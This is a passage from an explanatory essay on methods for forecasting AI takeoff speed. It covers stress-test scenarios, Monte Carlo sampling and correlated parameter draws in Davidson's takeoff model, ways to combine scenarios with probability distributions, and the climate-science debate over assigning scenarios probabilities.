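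The last defence is that a stress test doesn't have to be probable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank RAND, compares AI forecasting with defence planning. Military planners look for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and in need of preparation, and they prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. The report adds that planning for difficult cases often produces tools that also work in easier ones, and that planners should resist the temptation to focus on comfortable futures.

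This is a good reason to test a plan against a very fast takeoff, but it doesn't justify using the all-aggressive set. One of the criteria is that the scenario should be plausible, and a set that occurs once in 100,000 cases is unlikely to meet it. Preparation also takes people away from other work, and measures that would work in an eight-week takeoff, such as emergency powers to shut down data centres, may be useless or harmful in one that lasts three years.

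It is usually more informative to find out where a plan breaks than to test it only against the most extreme scenario. Suppose a safety plan needs at least a year between the first warning signs and full automation. In the invented example, takeoff lasts less than a year in about 9% of cases. That is a strong argument for changing the plan, but a planner who tested it only against the eight-week scenario could dismiss the failure as a 0.2% event. Testing with less extreme values for each parameter avoids this mistake.

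### Plausible steps and implausible stories

Detailed stories about the future have a similar problem. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has only an 11% chance of coming true. A reader who finds each step reasonable may still accept the whole story.

People find this hard to see because details make a story easier to imagine. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario required an invasion as well as the suspension.

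A scenario made of parameter values can have the same effect. If a modeller explains that AGI turns out to be cheap to train, that investors therefore rush to fund it, and that their money pays for better chips, each explanation makes the all-aggressive set feel more likely. Some of that increase is justified, since a real causal link does make the next step more likely. The rest comes only from how well the story fits together, and a modeller can check for it by writing down a probability for each step before connecting them.

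Taken too far, though, the objection would rule out every scenario, including the one that happens, because almost any precise description of a takeoff would look very unlikely in advance. Splitting a forecast into more steps can also make it look less likely without adding any reason to doubt it, especially if the person assigning the probabilities forgets that each step is conditional on the earlier ones, or that other paths lead to the same outcome. A scenario's low probability is a reason not to rely on its details, but a much weaker reason to doubt its outcome, just as 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 480 were both correct answers in the invented example.

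Each additional step that an argument requires makes the argument less likely to hold. The argument against decades-long takeoff requires all three of its links. If each is 85% likely to hold given the ones before it, all three hold 61% of the time, although a broken link would only make a very slow takeoff possible and wouldn't guarantee one. Davidson's strongest case for a fast takeoff instead lists several separate reasons, including a small effective FLOP gap and the possibility that AI capabilities jump suddenly. Adding another reason to this list makes a fast takeoff more likely, because the reasons don't all have to hold. For example, a sudden jump could make takeoff fast even if the gap were wide.

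## Drawing parameter values at random

The all-conservative and all-aggressive sets push every parameter in the same direction, whereas Monte Carlo analysis varies each parameter independently. A computer draws a random value for every parameter, runs the model and records the takeoff time, then repeats the process thousands of times. The share of runs with a takeoff under one year is the model's probability of such a takeoff, provided the modeller's ranges are right.

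### How Davidson drew the values

Epoch AI ran the FTM 10,000 times for Davidson's report. For almost every parameter, a draw has two steps:

1. Toss a fair coin to decide whether the value will lie between the conservative value and the best guess, or between the best guess and the aggressive value.
2. Pick a point in that half from a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal ratios equal probability. A growth rate between 10% and 12% is then as likely as one between 15% and 18%.

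The growth of world spending on AI chips, for example, has a conservative value of 10%, a best guess of 22% and an aggressive value of 40%. If the coin flip selects the slow half, from 10% to 22%, and the random point is midway along it on a log scale, the growth rate is the square root of 10 × 22, or 14.8%. A quarter of all draws fall below 14.8%, half fall below 22%, and a quarter fall above 29.7%.

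This method needs only the three numbers the modeller has already chosen for the scenarios, and it keeps the best guess as the median even when the range is lopsided. But in a lopsided range, the probability density changes abruptly at the best guess. For example, the returns to software research run from 0.8 to 1.25 in the slow half and from 1.25 to 5 in the fast half. Each half gets 50% of the probability, so values just below 1.25 are about three times as likely as values just above it. Nothing in the evidence suggests such a jump, so the shape of the distribution near its centre is not informative, though the jump probably does little harm to the results.

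The hard limits at the conservative and aggressive values matter more. For software returns, these values are 0.8 and 5, but the 10th and 90th percentiles of the draws are about 0.87 and 3.8. If a modeller meant 0.8 and 5 to be those percentiles, the simulation would understate their uncertainty.

AGI training requirements have no such limits, since Davidson drew them from Cotra's distribution. According to Open Philanthropy's footnotes, he raised the distribution's requirements by one order of magnitude, because AGI should be harder to train than transformative AI, and cut from 10% to 4% the probability that training needs more computation than evolution did. The most influential parameter can therefore take values far higher than anyone would choose for a conservative scenario, which probably explains many of the 11% of runs that don't reach full automation by 2100.

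### What the 10,000 runs gave

The takeoff times below include only the runs that reach full automation by 2100. The percentiles come from Davidson and the means from the *Monte Carlo analysis* page.

| Percentile | Years from 20% to 100% of all cognitive tasks | Years from 20% to 100% of software and hardware research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 |
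| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| 99th | 28.0 | 30.7 |
| Mean | 5.1 | 6.5 |

The 80% range for takeoff runs from 0.8 to 12.5 years, a factor of about 16. Interpolating between the percentiles puts roughly 15% of takeoffs under one year and roughly 15% over ten. Davidson traces the very fast ones mostly to two causes. In some simulations, the effective FLOP gap is small and developers can still greatly increase the share of the world's chips used in one training run, so they can cross most of the gap by spending more on chips. In others, AI has already automated a good part of AI research by the time takeoff begins.

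That also explains why the research column is slower. If AI research is easier to automate than other work, AI passes the 20% mark in research early, while progress is still slow, and passes it in the whole economy only after research has sped up.

Random error hardly affects these figures. About 8,900 runs reached full automation, so the estimated 10th percentile is almost certainly between the model's true 9th and 11th percentiles. Even the 99th percentile has about 89 runs beyond it. More runs would describe the model's output more precisely but add no new information about AI. However, 10,000 runs are too few to cover very rare combinations of values. In the invented example with five multipliers, all five factors reach their fast values once in 100,000 cases, so a simulation of this size would probably never produce that combination. A modeller who wants to see its effect has to set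 those values directly.

Davidson also lined up the same runs by their date of full automation to show how growth speeds up beforehand. Ten years before that date, the median time for software efficiency to double is 2.9 years. It falls to 2.4 years at five years before, 1.2 years at two years before, and 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, at one year before. Over the same period, world output goes from doubling every 21 years to doubling every 8 months or so, though Davidson says this growth is too fast because the model has no delay between developing AI and deploying it. Most of the acceleration in these runs comes in the last two years, so a "three-year takeoff" would not mean three years of steady change.

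### Why the median is 3 years when the best guess gives 5

About two thirds of the takeoffs are shorter than the 5 years in the best-guess run. This is surprising if every best guess is a median. In the five-multiplier example, setting each factor to its median does give the median takeoff, because the factors are independent and each is as likely to lengthen takeoff by a given ratio as to shorten it by the same ratio.

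Davidson gives two reasons why the FTM behaves differently. First, low AGI training requirements rule out a wide gap, so the simulation rejects combinations of the two. This makes the median gap 3.3 OOMs, narrower than his best guess of 4, and shortens the median takeoff from about 5 years to about 4. Second, the runs allow for AI research being much easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which shortens the median takeoff to about 3 years.

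The second reason is one-sided uncertainty, which a modeller can easily overlook. Imagining a sixth factor in the five-multiplier example shows the effect. The factor has an even chance of being 1 (no effect) or 0.5 (takeoff twice as fast). A cautious modeller might leave it at 1 in the best-guess run, since it may well have no effect, and get 5 years as before. But the median of the random runs falls to 3.5 years, because the new factor can shorten takeoff but can't lengthen it. A similar gap will appear whenever a modeller leaves a possible speed-up out of the best-guess run but includes it in the random draws.

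The mean of the runs is 5.1 years, almost the same as the best-guess result, but this is a coincidence. A minority of very long takeoffs raises the mean, while the best-guess run is slow for the reasons above.

There is another way to get 5 years by mistake. The *Monte Carlo analysis* page gives a median date of 2038.3 for AI that could automate 20% of tasks and 2043.3 for AI that could automate all of them. Subtracting one from the other gives 5.0 years, but the median takeoff is still 2.9. Three made-up runs show how this happens:

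| Run | 20% of tasks | 100% of tasks | Takeoff (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2032 | 2 |
| B | 2038 | 2046 | 8 |
| C | 2041 | 2043 | 2 |
| **Median** | **2038** | **2043** | **2** |

The median start comes from run B and the median finish from run C, so the five years between them isn't the takeoff time in any run. To get the median takeoff time, the modeller has to calculate the takeoff time within each run and then take the median.

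### The most likely year and the median year

*AI 2027* caused a similar misunderstanding. Its authors said that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year for AGI when they published, and that their medians were later. Many readers took the title to be the authors' median, the year by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive.

The two dates can be very far apart when a distribution has a long tail. Davidson's 2023 results for full automation show this well:

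| Period | Probability in the period | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025.7 to 2029.6 | 9% | 2.3% |
| 2029.6 to 2032.7 | 10% | 3.2% |
| 2032.7 to 2043.3 | 30% | 2.8% |
| 2043.3 to 2070.3 | 30% | 1.1% |

The most likely single year is probably around 2031, although the median is 2043. An author who wanted the most likely year could reasonably have set a story in 2031, but under the model that date would have had only about a 3% chance of being right, with most of the remaining probability on later years.

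The takeoff times are skewed in the same way. The distribution peaks at around one year, while the median is 2.9 years and the mean is 5.1. Two authors using the same 10,000 runs could therefore report figures that differ by a factor of five if one gives the "most likely" takeoff time and the other gives the "expected" time.

### Combinations that the present rules out

If the computer draws every parameter independently, many runs will contradict the evidence. Suppose Davidson is right that AI needs more than 10^27 FLOP of training to perform 20% of tasks, and a run draws a training requirement of 10^31 FLOP for AGI. The gap between the two requirements must then be less than 4 orders of magnitude. An independent draw could still set it at 8, which would put the 20% requirement at 10^23 FLOP. Developers had already passed that figure by 2022, so AI that year would have been able to do a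 fifth of the world's cognitive work.

This is not a rare accident. If half the draws for the gap spread evenly between 1 and 4 OOMs and half between 4 and 8, the share of impossible combinations is:

| AGI training requirements (FLOP) | Widest possible gap (OOMs) | Independent draws that exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 3 | 67% |
| 10^31 | 4 | 50% |
| 10^32 | 5 | 38% |
| 10^33 | 6 | 25% |
| 10^35 | 8 | 0% |

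The contradictions occur mostly where AGI is easy to train, so leaving them in would make takeoff look slow in the cases where it should be fast.

The floor of 10^27 is a judgement, and the *Takeoff speeds report* says that Davidson would lower it if he knew AGI needed only 10^30. This is reasonable, because if AGI is that close, AI that can do a fifth of the work should be closer too. A modeller therefore can't apply the same floor to every run.

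#### Correlating the draws

One remedy is to draw related parameters together. Davidson assumed a strong correlation between investment growth in different areas of AI, and medium correlations between AGI training requirements and both the gap and investment growth. He expects high requirements to go with a wide gap because, if AGI needs a kind of training that uses a great deal of compute, such as practice on tasks that take months, training that uses less compute is more likely to be enough for the first 20% of tasks.

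A common method for drawing correlated values starts with random numbers from a bell curve. For a correlation of 0.8 between chip spending and software spending, the modeler draws one number for chip spending, then multiplies it by 0.8 and adds 0.6 times a second, independent draw to get the number for software spending. The 0.6 keeps the spread the same, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The modeler then converts each number to a percentile and looks up that percentile in the parameter's own range.

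Suppose the first number is −1 and the fresh one is 0.5. Chip spending gets −1, which is the 16th percentile of a bell curve, and software spending gets −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5, the 31st percentile. With ranges of 10%, 22% and 40% for chips and 15%, 25% and 40% for software, the growth rates come out at 12.8% and 20.6%. Both are on the slow side, but chip spending is lower in its range. Correlating the draws leaves each range unchanged and makes slow values turn up together more often.

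#### Redrawing the impossible runs

Correlation makes contradictions rarer but doesn't remove them, so Davidson also redrew any run in which existing AI could already do more than 1% of the work in the economy or more than 5% of AI research. He kept the run's AGI training requirements and redrew everything else until the run met both limits. This cut the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

Discarding the whole run would be simpler than keeping its requirements, but it would distort the distribution of requirements. As the table above shows, with the 10^27 floor it would remove half of the runs at 10^31 and none of the runs at 10^35, so AGI would look harder to train than the modeller believed at the start. That shift is sometimes correct, because the weakness of existing AI is evidence that AGI is some way off. But according to Open Philanthropy's footnotes, Cotra had already adjusted her distribution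 for this evidence, so discarding whole runs would count it twice.

I find this mostly convincing. Cotra adjusted for the fact that transformative AI didn't seem close, while Davidson's test concerns much weaker AI. The two overlap but aren't the same, so some of the evidence in his test may have been new. If so, the requirements should have risen a little. Someone who starts from a distribution that ignores existing AI should discard the whole run.

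The test in a current simulation also needs to set a minimum for what existing AI can do, as well as a maximum. In 2023 the danger was runs in which existing AI could do too much. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a later revision of the FTM's inputs, estimates that AI could probably already automate something like 1 to 10% of AI research tasks. Davidson's original limit of 5% would exclude half of that range. The revision lowers AGI training requirements from 10^36 to about 10^32 FLOP, because requirements as high as 10^36 don't fit with AI that is already this useful. A current simulation will also have to redraw values more often, since wide gaps are harder to fit below 10^32 than below 10^36.

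### How much correlation widens the range

When the five multipliers were independent, the all-aggressive result of 0.16 years was at about the 0.2nd percentile. The next case gives every pair of multipliers a correlation of 0.5 on the log scale and leaves them otherwise unchanged.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. In units of one factor's variance, the five variances add up to 5. The ten pairs each contribute 2 × 0.5 = 1, which adds another 10. The total is 15, so the standard deviation is √15, or 3.87, instead of √5, or 2.24.

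The 80% range for takeoff now runs from 5 years divided by 2^3.87 to 5 years multiplied by 2^3.87, or about 0.34 to 73 years. The all-aggressive result is 5 × 1.28 ÷ 3.87 = 1.65 standard deviations below the median, which is about the 5th percentile. Other correlations give:

| Correlation between each pair | 80% range for takeoff (years) | Chance of a takeoff as short as 0.16 years |
|---|---|---|
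| 0 | 1.1 to 23.6 | 0.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.56 to 45 | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.34 to 73 | 4.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.23 to 111 | 7.6% |
| 1 | 0.16 to 160 | 10% |

The median is 5 years in every row, but even a small correlation has a large effect on the extremes. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.25 makes an eight-week takeoff about ten times as likely. A modeller who assumes independence because the correlations "seem weak" could therefore be badly wrong about the conservative and aggressive scenarios and only moderately wrong about everything else.

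The chance that all five factors are at or beyond their fast values rises even more, from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 170, but is still much lower than the 1 in 20 chance of the outcome. Correlation therefore makes the all-aggressive set a much more reasonable stress test for speed, although its combination of values remains unlikely.

Correlations between parameters can widen or narrow the range of takeoff times. Davidson's three main correlations widen it, because they pair slow values with slow values. But if governments respond to disappointing software progress by buying more chips, slow software progress will tend to go with higher chip spending, and their effects will partly cancel.

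#### Two errors that may not cancel

Davidson's hard limits make extreme results too rare. He also thinks he overstated the correlations, which would make extreme results too common. The five-multiplier example allows a rough test of whether these two errors cancel.

If 0.5 and 2 become hard limits for each factor, with the values between them spread evenly on a log scale as in Davidson's method, the 80% range for takeoff narrows to about 1.6 to 16 years with no correlation. With the same limits and a correlation of 0.5, it widens to about 0.6 to 40 years.

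If the right model has no hard limits and a correlation of 0.25, its 80% range is 0.56 to 45 years, and a modeller who made both errors would get nearly the right answer. But if the factors are independent, the right range is 1.1 to 23.6 years, and the modeller's range is much too wide.

Even when the errors happen to cancel at the 10th and 90th percentiles, they don't cancel further out. A correlation of 0.25 without limits gives a 2.1% chance of a takeoff shorter than eight weeks, while the model with limits can't produce one. Similarly, the FTM's 10th and 90th percentiles might be about right while its 1st and 99th are not, and a reader would consult those outer percentiles about an extreme scenario.

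Modellers can't easily act on Davidson's admission without knowing how large the overstatement is. Nobody has data on how takeoff parameters vary together, because no takeoff has happened. In practice, they can run the simulation with weak, medium and strong correlations and report how far the percentiles move. If the 10th percentile barely changes, they don't need to settle the argument about correlations.

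### A simulation with three parameters

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 study for Forethought uses a much simpler design. It begins when AI can fully automate AI research, and asks how much AI progress would then be squeezed into a short time by better software alone. The model has three main parameters, each with a log-uniform distribution over its whole range:

| Parameter | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
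| Initial speed-up of software progress, compared with 2020 to 2024 | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limits of AI software | 6 to 16 OOMs of efficiency | not given |

A single log-uniform distribution needs no coin toss and avoids the step in the middle of the FTM's distributions. Its median is always the geometric mean of the endpoints, so a range of 2 to 32 has a median of 8, and a range of 0.4 to 3.6 has a median of 1.2. A modeller whose best guess differs from the median has to move one end of the range to make them match.

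The range for software returns is also more balanced than the FTM's, extending by a factor of three in each direction from its median. The median is close to Davidson's old best guess of 1.25, but the lower end is further down, which puts about 42% of the probability below 1, where progress slows after the initial jump, compared with 25% in the FTM. This agrees with the earlier argument that 0.8 was too high for a conservative value.

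The results are probabilities of passing a threshold. Davidson and Houlden put about 60% on at least three years of AI progress happening within one year, and about 40% on it happening within four months. For at least ten years of progress, the figures are about 20% and 10%. These can't be compared directly with the FTM's takeoff times, because the period they cover begins roughly where an FTM takeoff ends, and they measure the amount of progress in a fixed time. But this form is useful because someone deciding whether a regulator could keep up can read the probability directly, without working out which percentile corresponds to "too fast".

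With so few parameters, it is easy to see which assumption is behind a result. Davidson and Houlden treat one OOM of efficiency as about one year of progress, since effective compute for training had recently been growing about tenfold a year. A run that draws a distance of less than 10 OOMs therefore can't contain ten years of progress, whatever values it draws for the other two parameters. That rules out 40% or 52% of runs, depending on whether the log-uniform distribution applies to the efficiency itself or to the number of OOMs. The 20% figure for ten years of progress thus depends largely on a guess about the ultimate limits of software, about which there is very little evidence. Raising the upper end from 16 OOMs to 25 would make ten-year jumps more likely without any new information about how fast AI research can go.

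Parameters can be correlated even in a small model. If experiments need a lot of computing power and chips are scarce, the initial speed-up will be smaller and later progress will probably slow down sooner. The initial speed-up and the returns should then be positively correlated, and anyone reusing this design should try linking them. The model has three parameters, so there are only three pairs to consider, compared with 120 for the FTM's sixteen main parameters.

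## Combining scenarios with parameter distributions

A Monte Carlo analysis gives the probability of a one-year takeoff, while a scenario shows how one would happen, so modellers need to combine them to get both. There are at least four ways to do this. Modellers can look up where an existing scenario falls among the random runs, run a separate simulation for each side of a dispute, work backwards from a chosen result, or sort the runs by outcome and look for what the fast ones have in common.

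### Finding the outer sets among the random runs

The easiest approach is to keep the all-conservative and all-aggressive sets as stress tests and report the percentile of each one's output. The modeller runs each set, notes the takeoff time and counts how many random runs are at least as fast. If 150 out of 10,000 are, the set is at the 1.5th percentile.

Planners can use a scenario's percentile to judge how much it matters if a plan fails in that scenario. In the five-multiplier example, the all-aggressive takeoff of eight weeks is at the 0.2nd percentile, while a one-year takeoff is at the 9th. Failing only in the eight-week case is therefore a much smaller weakness than failing whenever takeoff lasts less than a year.

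The central scenario should also be reported with its percentile, because the label "best guess" doesn't show where it falls in the distribution. The FTM's best-guess takeoff of 5 years is longer than about two thirds of the random runs. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* addresses this by listing both the date the model gives when every parameter is at its median and the median date from the simulations. These two dates sometimes differ significantly.

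Percentile labels can also confuse people about direction. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author of *AI 2027* suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". That is far more informative than "plausible", but its percentiles run from slowest to fastest. In Davidson's tables they run from fastest to slowest, so the same scenario would be at the 20th percentile. Writing "one outcome in five is faster than this" avoids the problem.

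This procedure fails when the simulation can't produce anything as extreme as the set. Davidson's sampling never goes beyond the conservative and aggressive values of most parameters, so an all-aggressive set would come out at or near the zeroth percentile however likely such a takeoff was. The modeller has to let the draws go past those values before looking up the percentile. The percentile also depends on correlations between factors. If each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the eight-week takeoff moves from the 0.2nd percentile to about the 5th. When the correlations are unknown, it is more honest to report "somewhere between the 0.2nd and 5th percentile" than either figure alone.

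Models like the FTM give a single takeoff time for a set of fixed values only because they leave out luck. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) fixes every parameter and lets research ideas arrive at random. The 95th percentile of the time left until the model's intelligence explosion is about 1.2 times the 5th percentile if each idea improves the technology by 1%, and more than three times the 5th percentile if each idea doubles it. A stress test that depends on a few big breakthroughs should therefore have a range of takeoff times.

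### Sampling around a disputed assumption

When informed people disagree about an influential assumption, a modeller can build one scenario for each position and draw the other parameters at random. Each scenario then produces a full distribution of outcomes, and readers can start from the position they find most convincing.

Davidson repeated the Monte Carlo analysis with lower AGI training requirements because his median estimate of them was higher than some other people's.

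| Result | Median requirements of 10^36 FLOP | Median requirements of 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of full automation by | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| 20% chance by | 2032.7 | 2028.6 |
| 50% chance by | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| 80% chance by | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
| Takeoff, 10th percentile (years) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Takeoff, median (years) | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Takeoff, 90th percentile (years) | 12.5 | 6.1 |

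Cutting the requirements by a factor of 100,000 brings the median date forward by almost ten years but shortens the median takeoff by only 14 months. That is still 40% of the original median takeoff, and the chance of a takeoff under one year roughly doubles, from about 15% to 30%. For tasks within AI research, the fast end of the distribution hardly changes, with the 20th percentile at 2.2 years in both runs. Someone worried mainly about how quickly AI could take over AI research would therefore learn little about the fastest cases from settling this dispute.

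#### Weighting the two runs

Suppose a reader finds the two positions equally convincing and wants the probability of full automation by late 2032:

1. In the main run, the probability by 2032.7 (about September 2032) is 20%.
2. In the rerun, the probability is 20% by 2028.6 and 50% by 2033.7. The date 2032.7 is about 80% of the way from one to the other, so interpolation gives 20 + 0.8 × 30 = 44%.
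3. The average of 20% and 44% is 32%, or about one third.

More generally, a reader who gives the rerun a weight of *w* gets (20 + 24*w*)%. A weight of 0.25 gives 26% and a weight of 0.75 gives 38%. If a decision would be the same at either figure, the people making it don't have to agree on the weights.

Modelers should average the probabilities rather than the inputs. A single run with requirements fixed at the midpoint, 10^33.5 FLOP, would represent a view that neither side holds and leave out the early and late dates that each side considers likely.

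Combining the takeoff times requires a small correction, because they cover only the runs that reach full automation by 2100. Those were 89% of runs in the main analysis and between 90% and 99% in the rerun. If the two views start with equal weights, the correction moves the weights for takeoff times no further than 47% for the main analysis and 53% for the rerun. The combined median takeoff time is about 2.3 years.

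The weight on the rerun is the reader's confidence that its distribution summarises the evidence better than the main one. It isn't the probability that AGI needs 10^31 FLOP, since both distributions are wide and the main one also includes some low requirements. Equal weights would be hard to defend now because a later revision of the FTM's inputs put the requirements at about 10^32 FLOP, much closer to the rerun. Both runs still use 2023 values for all other inputs.

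#### What can go wrong

The number of scenarios grows quickly with the number of assumptions that vary between them. With three positions on each assumption, two assumptions make nine scenarios and five make 243. The practical limit is one or two assumptions, and the best candidates are those that strongly affect the result and that new data won't settle soon.

The other parameters also have to be consistent with the disputed one. If AGI needs only 10^31 FLOP, a gap of 8 OOMs is impossible, so the simulation redraws the gap. The difference between Davidson's two runs therefore reflects narrower gaps as well as lower training requirements. This is the right comparison for estimating what to expect if AGI takes little compute to train. Measuring the effect of training requirements alone would require holding the gap fixed and leaving out the runs where it doesn't fit.

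A more recent example uses the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts when AI will reach milestones from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. *TasteVal* (2026) measures research taste, meaning how well AI chooses and designs experiments compared with human experts. Replacing the model's existing estimate of research taste with the one from *TasteVal* raises the probability of a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste alone is enough to keep progress accelerating, from 51% to 88%. It also moves the median date for superintelligence from 2030.5 to 2028.9.

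Giving the old and new estimates equal weight would put the probability of a taste-only singularity at about 70%. But *TasteVal* calls the substitution naive. The substitution assumes that the recent trend will continue and that performance on quick, easily checked tasks carries over to research at the leading companies. A reader who doubts those assumptions should give the new estimate less than half the weight.

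### Working back from a result

A planner may not care about any particular parameter and only want a reasonable example of a fast takeoff. The modeller can then choose the result first, such as the 10th percentile of takeoff time, and find the most probable set of inputs that produces it.

In the five-multiplier example, the 10th percentile is 1.06 years. Setting every multiplier to its own 10th percentile, 0.5, overshoots badly and gives eight weeks. The right values come from the following steps:

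1. Measure how far each multiplier's logarithm is from its median, in standard deviations, and call that distance *z*. A multiplier of 0.5 has a *z* of −1.28, so in general the multiplier is 2^(*z*/1.28).
2. The sum of five independent *z* values has a standard deviation of √5. Takeoff is at its 10th percentile when the sum is −1.28 × √5, or −2.87.
3. The probability density of a combination is proportional to e^(−*Q*/2), where *Q* is the sum of the five squared *z* values. The most probable combination is therefore the one with the smallest *Q*.
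4. When numbers have a fixed total, the sum of their squares is smallest if they are all equal. For example, −1 and −1 add up to −2 and their squares add up to 2, while −2 and 0 have the same total but their squares add up to 4.
5. Each *z* is therefore −2.87/5, or −0.57, and each multiplier is 2^(−0.57/1.28), or **0.73**.

As a check, 5 years × 0.73^5 is about 1.06 years (using the unrounded 0.7335). Each multiplier is at about its 28th percentile, so five mildly fast inputs are enough to produce a takeoff so fast that only one run in ten would be faster. The density at this combination is about 27 times that at the all-aggressive set. The matching slow scenario, at the 90th percentile, sets each multiplier to 1.36 and gives 23.6 years.

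If the parameters have unequal influence, the influential ones should move further. Suppose the first multiplier has four times as much influence on a log scale as each of the others. The most probable combination that gives the new 10th percentile then has the first multiplier at 0.54, close to its fast value, and the other four at 0.86. Correlation also justifies more extreme values. With equal influence and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, every multiplier is 0.58 instead of 0.73. The multipliers all reach 0.5 only if the parameters are perfectly correlated, so only then is the all-aggressive set the right 10th-percentile scenario.

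The FTM has no such formula, but a modeller can use its random runs. About 180 of the roughly 8,900 runs that reach full automation lie between the 9th and 11th percentiles of takeoff time. They can convert the parameters of each of these runs to *z* values and pick the run with the smallest sum of squares, adjusted for the correlations between parameters. That run is a complete scenario and already satisfies the model's limits on what existing AI can do.

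This method's weakness is that most fast takeoffs don't look like the most probable one. Among runs of the five-multiplier example that last exactly 1.06 years, each multiplier has a median of 0.73 but an 80% range from 0.39 to 1.36. In more than three quarters of these runs, at least one multiplier is slower than its median across all runs, and faster values of the others offset it. A planner who prepared only for five mildly fast inputs could be surprised by a takeoff with one very fast input and several ordinary ones.

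A scenario chosen for its takeoff time may have an unusual AGI date, because a narrow gap shortens takeoff but delays AGI. If a plan depends on both takeoff time and AGI date, the modeller should look for runs close to the chosen value of each.

### Looking for groups among the runs

A modeller can look for the most common routes to a fast takeoff instead of picking one. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out a method for this, called scenario discovery, in *Thinking inside the Box* (2010). Researchers have since applied it to problems including climate policy and water management, according to *Scenario discovery*. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues describe the method's scenarios as sets of futures in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals, in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (2015).

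For a takeoff model, the steps are:

1. Choose an outcome that would make a plan fail, such as a takeoff under one year, and mark every run that has it.
2. Use a search algorithm to find simple limits on a few parameters, such as "the gap is below 2 OOMs", that contain many marked runs and few unmarked ones.
3. Calculate the *coverage*, which is the share of all marked runs that fall inside the limits, and the *density*, which is the share of runs inside the limits that are marked.
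4. Describe each group of runs as a scenario.

This works better when a few parameters dominate. When the five multipliers in the example have equal influence, 9% of takeoffs last less than a year. The limit "the first multiplier is below 0.5" then has only 30% coverage and 27% density, so it misses most of the fast takeoffs, and most of the runs it includes aren't fast. But if the first multiplier has four times as much influence as the others, the limit "below 0.67" has about 72% coverage and about 80% density, so that condition alone would make a good scenario.

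The FTM is closer to the lopsided case. Davidson gives two main causes of takeoffs under one year, a narrow gap crossed by using more chips and the early automation of AI research. This is already an informal version of the exercise. The two causes would make separate fast scenarios that call for different preparations. Limits on the size of training runs would greatly slow the chip-driven takeoff but slow the research-driven one less.

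As with correlations, parameters that separate the groups don't necessarily cause the difference. The modeller can check by changing one parameter at a time within the group. The FTM also has dozens of parameters, so some will seem to separate the groups by chance. A good test for this is to search for limits in half of the runs and calculate their coverage and density in the other half.

The groups also depend on the threshold, so a scenario that disappears when "under one year" becomes "under 14 months" isn't worth naming. Runs that don't reach full automation by 2100 need their own group, because leaving them out would remove many of the cases that a conservative scenario should describe. Forecasters can also sort runs by how well they fit recent events, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) did in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

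### The dispute over giving scenarios probabilities

Modellers could assign probabilities to the scenarios that three of these procedures produce, and the outer sets at least get a percentile. In 2001, climate researchers disputed whether modellers should publish such numbers. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions without saying that any was more likely than the others.

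The climatologist Stephen Schneider argued in *What Is "Dangerous" Climate Change?* that policymakers need probabilities to decide how much effort to put into avoiding severe warming. If experts don't provide them, less knowledgeable readers will supply their own. He also showed that the apparent chance of passing a given level of warming depends heavily on how analysts combine emissions scenarios with estimates of the climate's response.

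Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had both worked on the IPCC scenarios, replied in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate*. They argued that scientists can estimate many probabilities in natural systems from repeated measurements, but that emissions depend on social and political choices that influence one another and happen only once. They thought replacing that uncertainty with experts' guesses would create false precision.

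Schneider was right that readers assign weights even when none are published. The three sets in the five-multiplier example give takeoffs of 0.16, 5 and 160 years. A reader who sees them without probabilities might reasonably give each one third, and so put 33% on a takeoff of eight weeks or less, when its probability under the distribution is 0.2%. Leaving out the probabilities doesn't prevent false precision here, because readers then choose their own without having seen the distribution.

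Grübler and Nakićenović were right about choices. A government deciding whether to limit training runs shouldn't give its own decision a 30% probability and average over it, because the resulting forecast would describe neither the world with limits nor the world without them. It needs a separate distribution for each option. A foreign government or a small company doesn't control that decision, so it can reasonably assign it a probability. Whether an assumption should carry a probability therefore depends partly on whether the reader controls it.

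The AI Futures Project had this problem in its own forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that they hadn't been clear about whether their dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Their supplementary materials implied that the dates did, but some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite. The team decided to forecast what happens if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. The probabilities then cover only the technical questions, and readers can make their own assumptions about deliberate slowdowns.

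The objection to false precision is harder to answer because nobody has observed an AI takeoff. But a modeller can publish a range of probabilities, such as the 26% to 38% from weighting Davidson's two runs differently. A planner can also ask how likely a scenario would have to be before it changed a decision. If preparing for a very fast takeoff costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if one happened, it is worthwhile at any probability above 5%, so people who disagree about whether the probability is 10% or 40% can still agree to prepare.

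### One model, several forecasters

People who share a model can disagree about its inputs, so the AI Futures Project publishes a separate distribution for each forecaster. Each forecaster chooses parameter values and then adjusts the results for things the model leaves out.

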